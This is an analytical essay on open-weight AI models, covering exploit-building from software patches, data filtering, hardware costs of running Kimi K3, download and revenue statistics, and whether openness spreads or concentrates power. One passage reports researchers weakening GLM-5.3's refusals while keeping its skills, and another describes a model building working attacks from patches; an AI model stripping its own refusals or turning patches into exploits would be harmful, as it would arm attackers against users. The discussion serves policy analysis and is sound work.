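Anthropic reported that its restricted model, Mythos Preview, had already built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox patches, and 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is private. Withholding the model kept a convenient version of this ability from most attackers, but only for some months. Meanwhile, the partners' repairs gave anyone with a good enough model more patches to study.

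Ament and colleagues do not claim that open models favour attackers overall. They advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If every fix went into the next weekly update and an attacker needed two days to exploit it, a fix published at a random moment would still be public for more than two days before the update about 71% of the time. Keeping the fix private until the update would deprive users of very little, since they can't install it before then.

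Even after an update is released, it can take more than six months to reach 90% of an organisation's machines, according to research cited by Lbath and colleagues. This delay qualifies Shevlane and Dafoe's view that software is easy to repair at scale. Even so, Lbath and colleagues have so far found no noticeable change in the usual time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack, although the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Epoch AI showed what an attacker could do cheaply, but the public records suggest that few attackers were doing it yet.

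### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer that wants to publish weights can try to withhold only the dangerous capabilities. Refusals are a weak way to do this, because the model still has the ability to do what it refuses. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and that the model kept most of its normal skills. A developer can also filter the data before training. If the model never sees material about attacks, a user who wants its help with them has to find the material and train the model on it.

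Filtering may not remove much of a model's hacking ability, though. Mosk notes that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for hacking, and that its skill came from better reasoning about code and an improved ability to work alone. A developer can't filter those out without ruining the model for ordinary programming. Filtering can also make the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks to find and repair flaws.

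Filtering probably delays opportunists more than skilled adversaries, who can collect the missing material and pay for the extra training. But GLM-5.3 is already available to download, so opportunists disappointed by a filtered model could switch to it for free. Filtering can therefore delay attackers only where the unfiltered model would have been better than every open model they already have. Open models also keep improving. Ament and colleagues cite early benchmark data suggesting that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro may be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

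## Who can use knowledge that is open to all

Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and anyone may download them. The download is 1.56 terabytes, almost fifty times the memory of a top gaming graphics card, so most people who download the model can't run it. Even when everyone is allowed to use knowledge, using it takes hardware, skilled people and an organisation willing to change how it works.

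### Learning from other people's research

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) study why some firms learn more than others from the same outside knowledge. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, understand it and apply it. It depends mostly on what the staff already know, and a firm builds it partly by doing research of its own. In their model, firm $i$ gains new knowledge of

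$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\left(\theta \sum_{j \neq i} M_j + T\right)$$

where $M_i$ is its own research, $M_j$ is the research of rival $j$, and $\theta$ is the share of rivals' research that becomes available to others. $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities. The firm's absorptive capacity, $\gamma_i$, lies between 0 and 1.

Openness raises $\theta$. Suppose a firm's rivals do 100 units of research, and publication raises $\theta$ from 0.3 to 0.9. A firm with an absorptive capacity of 0.8 then learns 72 units from them instead of 24, and one with a capacity of 0.1 learns 9 instead of 3. Both learn three times as much, but the difference between them grows from 21 units to 63. Publishing for everyone can therefore help the strongest followers most. A firm that cuts its own research and relies on other people's papers may also understand fewer of them.

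Nobody can observe a firm's absorptive capacity directly, so researchers often use its research spending as a substitute. But a big research budget may only show that the firm is rich. In *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006) reviewed 289 papers on the subject and complained that the field had come to take the concept for granted.

The idea also applies more to papers than to weights. Moonshot's engineers already did most of the learning needed to build K3, and a company can use the model without knowing how they trained it. The company still needs someone who can install the model, connect it to company data and notice wrong answers.

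### Adoption and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, can improve almost every part of an economy. Ding argues that the country that gains most from them is the one that adopts them most widely, even if others invented them or lead the industries that make them. For these technologies, he rejects a common view that a country gets ahead by dominating the newest industries.

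In two of Ding's cases, a country led in new industries without becoming the leading economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, partly by spreading machine-based manufacturing through many industries. In the 1980s Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but American businesses adopted computers more widely. Ding attributes such differences largely to training, because a technology spreads through large numbers of ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

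If he is right, a country's six-month lead in the best model matters less than how many of its firms and public services use AI well. Open weights would then help any country with enough engineers, even one that trains no large models.

However, Ding's cases took decades, and AI's effects might come sooner. If a developer's model can do AI research, the developer can use it to build a better model without waiting for factories or hospitals to adopt AI. Some technologies also change the balance of power with very few users, as the atomic bomb did. Ding's thesis is more convincing for AI as an aid to ordinary work than for AI as a weapon or an automated researcher.

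### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 has 896 component networks called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves a lot of computation but little memory. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory for the model to run at a reasonable speed.

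vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips have about 1.5 terabytes of memory between them, which is too little even for the weights, so K3 needs at least 16 of those.

Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked chips for running the model. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, says the model runs more efficiently when many chips can exchange data quickly. The recommendation is for serving large numbers of users, and the hosting company Northflank notes that Moonshot has published no minimum.

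| Hardware | Total memory | What it can run |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 gigabytes | A compressed model of up to about 40 billion parameters |
| One server with 8 B300 chips | About 2.3 terabytes | K3, barely |
| Two servers with 8 H200 chips each | About 2.3 terabytes | K3, with some effort |
| 64 or more linked chips | Depends on the chips | K3 for many users at once |

The effort in the third row is a small example of absorptive capacity. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report posted on Hugging Face, describes getting K3 to work on these older chips, which most of the official instructions don't cover. One program failed because of a memory bug while loading the weights, but another worked. The user shared the details to save other people time, so the next team needs a little less skill.

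At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, renting eight chips all year costs about $350,000, and renting 64 costs $2.8 million. A medium-sized company or a university could afford eight chips if it had a good reason, but hardly any individual could. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists few structural changes in K3.1 Pro, the November update, so that model probably needs similar hardware.

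People who can't afford the chips to run K3 can pay a hosting company to run it for them. They then depend on a company for access, as customers of a closed model do, but if several hosts compete, a customer whom one host turns away can try another. K3's licence limits this competition. According to Interconnected, any company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to K3 as a cloud service, and almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recalls that the licence for K2, the previous generation, only required large commercial users to display the model's name.

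### What fits on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long frontier performance takes to reach a home computer. It considered models that fit on a single gaming card, the best of which was then the RTX 5090, at under $2,500. The card holds 32 billion bytes. About 7.1 billion go on keeping track of the conversation and 2.1 billion on other overheads, and a compressed model takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter. The largest model that fits therefore has about

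$$\frac{32 - 7.1 - 2.1}{0.54} \approx 42 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 40 billion. K3 is seventy times that size.

The best models that fit on a graphics card trailed the frontier by 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, by just over seven months on two exams in science and general knowledge, and by 12.4 months in a ranking based on users' votes. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

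The calculation also assumes fairly short conversations. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 16 billion bytes to keep track of them, which leaves room for a model with at most about 25 billion parameters.

Epoch AI's list of findings on open models, which runs to October 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on an RTX 5090 by late 2027, roughly 18 months later. GLM-5.2 was itself four to seven months behind the closed frontier in AISI's security tests. If it was about as far behind in general, the forecast implies a total wait of about two years, twice the top of Epoch AI's range. The forecast is one person's guess, which he calls conservative, but a longer wait would make sense because the best open models have become much larger while the card still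 has 32 gigabytes of memory.

### Who downloads open models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). The 200 most popular models, about one in ten thousand, accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

Chinese developers have gained the most users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which analysed 851,000 models on Hugging Face, found a steep decline in American companies' share of downloads. According to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, Chinese developers accounted for 44.2% of downloads of popular new models, American developers for 27.9%, and individual users for 13.9%.

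Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular family of open models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports more than three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. But the Qwen figure comes from Alibaba, while the other two come from Hugging Face. According to *Technically*, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads on Hugging Face in February, a rate that would give only about 0.9 billion in six months. Alibaba may have counted other sites too, or downloads may have risen very quickly.

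Derivative models, which people make by altering an existing one, are better evidence of use because making one takes work. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's own count of 151,448, which is still far more than Google's 82,506. About 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. Most people who alter a model probably choose a small one, so these counts are weak evidence of how many people can use anything like K3.

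American companies are among the users of Chinese open models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, in The Record (2026). The examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work.

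By Ding's reasoning, the United States may gain more from this than China does. An American company that cuts its costs with a free model from China's Alibaba keeps the savings, while Alibaba gets some influence and perhaps a future cloud customer. The chairs' worry about depending on foreign software is separate, and it is reasonable even if the economic benefit is large.

### Usage and revenue

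Downloads don't show how much work a model does. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, looked instead at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models and handles about 1% of spending on running AI models. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Their average price relative to open models was therefore

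$$\frac{96/80}{4/20} = 6$$

times as high.

MIT Sloan quotes Nagle as saying that OpenRouter attracts people who are willing to switch between models, so closed models probably had an even larger share among other hosted services. But OpenRouter's data leaves out open models that companies run on their own chips, and nobody counts those tokens.

Customers pay six times as much for closed models as for open ones, but in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle says that closed models don't necessarily dominate because they are better. Nathan Lambert partly disagrees. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argues that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open ones with similar benchmark scores. He expects closed models to keep the market for assistants to office workers, who bring new problems all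 the time, while open models take over repetitive tasks. A company can test a model thoroughly on a task that it repeats a million times, so it doesn't need to trust the supplier as much.

Usage has since moved a long way towards open models. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put their share at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in one week in mid-2026. If closed models still cost six times as much, they would have earned

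$$\frac{6 \times 30.9}{6 \times 30.9 + 69.1} \approx 73\%$$

of the revenue from less than a third of the tokens. The actual price ratio may have changed, and a single week on one service is a small sample. Still, open models could do most of the routine work while closed developers collected most of the money, which they need to train the next models.

### Whether openness spreads power

People who favour open weights often argue that a few companies and states should not control the most powerful technology. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that openness lets users inspect a model, change it, keep their data private and decide how to run it. Nobody can cut off their access to the model, either. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. A foreign company that relied on Fable 5 would have had to find a replacement,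 while one that ran K3 on its own chips could have carried on. Lambert expects governments and other institutions to take more interest in open models as they realise that a handful of companies could control very powerful AI.

Critics reply that a free model is worth most to whoever has the most chips. The size of this effect depends on how useful AI work divides among the owners of compute. If owner $i$ has $c_i$ of the world's compute, and its best model does $q_i$ of useful work per unit, its share of all AI work is

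$$s_i = \frac{q_i c_i}{\sum_j q_j c_j}$$

If a leading company has half the compute and a private model three times as productive as anyone else's, it does 75% of the work. A small country with 0.1% of the compute does 0.05%. If the company publishes the model, its share falls to 50%, and the small country's doubles to 0.1%.

Publication therefore removes the advantage of having a better model, but not of having more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, or about $40 billion a year. At $5 per chip per hour, $40 billion would rent about 57,000 sets of 16 chips for a year, and each set could run a copy of K3.

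Shares of total AI work matter in a contest, such as a price war or a cyberattack against a defended network, but much less to a clinic that wants help reading scans. In the example, publication triples the amount of AI work the small country can do, which benefits the country even if others still do far more.

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) treats openness as one way leading companies organise the businesses that depend on them. Foster calls this "strategic market openness" because companies open the parts of their work that help them compete. Moonshot, for example, gives away its model weights but uses its licence to keep control over large-scale resale. Alibaba offers Qwen through its own cloud platform, so a popular free model can bring in paying customers. Foster criticises the leading companies' power but thinks their rivalry may let others learn from them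 and perhaps catch up.

Closed developers also learn from their customers. Lambert points out that training increasingly relies on realistic tasks, and that people who use a company's coding agent at work show the company what those tasks are. A developer that only posts weights doesn't see how people use them. This advantage would remain even if every closed developer published its methods.

### Models that stay inside the company

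Open weights can close the quality gap only for models that developers release. OpenAI and Anthropic found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. A company could use such a model for its own research for months before outsiders knew about it.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on things like the company's culture. By a broader count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve more of these models for themselves.

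| Reason | Points towards | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Release would help competitors | Keeping the model internal | 12 |
| Chips are scarce, and research may be a better use for them | Keeping the model internal | 10 |
| Others could misuse or distil the model | Keeping the model internal | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Public release | 10 |
| Governments may intervene | Public release | 7 |

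One researcher reasoned that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If so, a company would give up a lot by renting those chips to customers, unless the customers paid nearly as much. But a startup founder in the study pointed out that a company that sells nothing can't easily raise the next $20 billion. Companies can partly avoid this choice by distilling the internal model into cheaper ones and selling those.

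These forecasts came from a small, self-selected group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts. Still, the researchers' reasoning has held up fairly well. Since then, Anthropic has withheld one of its strongest models from the public for security reasons, competition has intensified, and the chip shortage has worsened.

The most serious problem for the claim that open weights prevent concentrated power is that leading developers can use their best models internally without releasing them. A rival can download an older model, but the leader may already be using a better one to build the next. This objection depends on AI research speeding up a great deal once models do most of it. The academics in the study doubted this more than the company researchers did.

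### Who gains from openness

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on advances in capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a hospital that gets a better model must still decide who checks its answers, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. They also take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

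If this argument is right, a hospital loses little by using a six-month-old model, since it may need years to reorganise around any model. That would make open weights more valuable and a short national lead less valuable. The argument is weakest for AI companies, which have few old procedures to change, employ plenty of people who understand the models, and use their own product to improve it.

Openness therefore helps some groups much more than others.

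| Group | What open weights allow | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a gaming card | Private use of a small model at little cost | The hardware for a model like K3 |
| Company with good engineers | A cheap model adapted to its own tasks | The closed developers' best models |
| University laboratory | Studying and altering a model directly | The compute to train a frontier model |
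| Government with a data centre and staff | A service that no foreign supplier can switch off | A guarantee that someone will release the next model |
| Country with few chips or engineers | Cheaper hosted AI | The means to run or adapt a large model itself |

The company in the second row probably gains the most money, and the government in the fourth row probably gains the most independence. China also gains influence, because developers around the world build on its companies' models. Lambert expects American open models to slowly start winning back users in early 2027, helped by releases from Google and Nvidia.

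Countries with few chips and engineers can legally download K3 like any other country, but they benefit less from it. Rai reports that Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Malaysia and Singapore have large data centres where a local company could run an open model if it could afford the chips. A business in a country without such data centres has to rent a large model from abroad, and the foreign host can raise the price or end the service. A small model on a local computer avoids that risk, but someone still has to adapt it to the work and maintain it.
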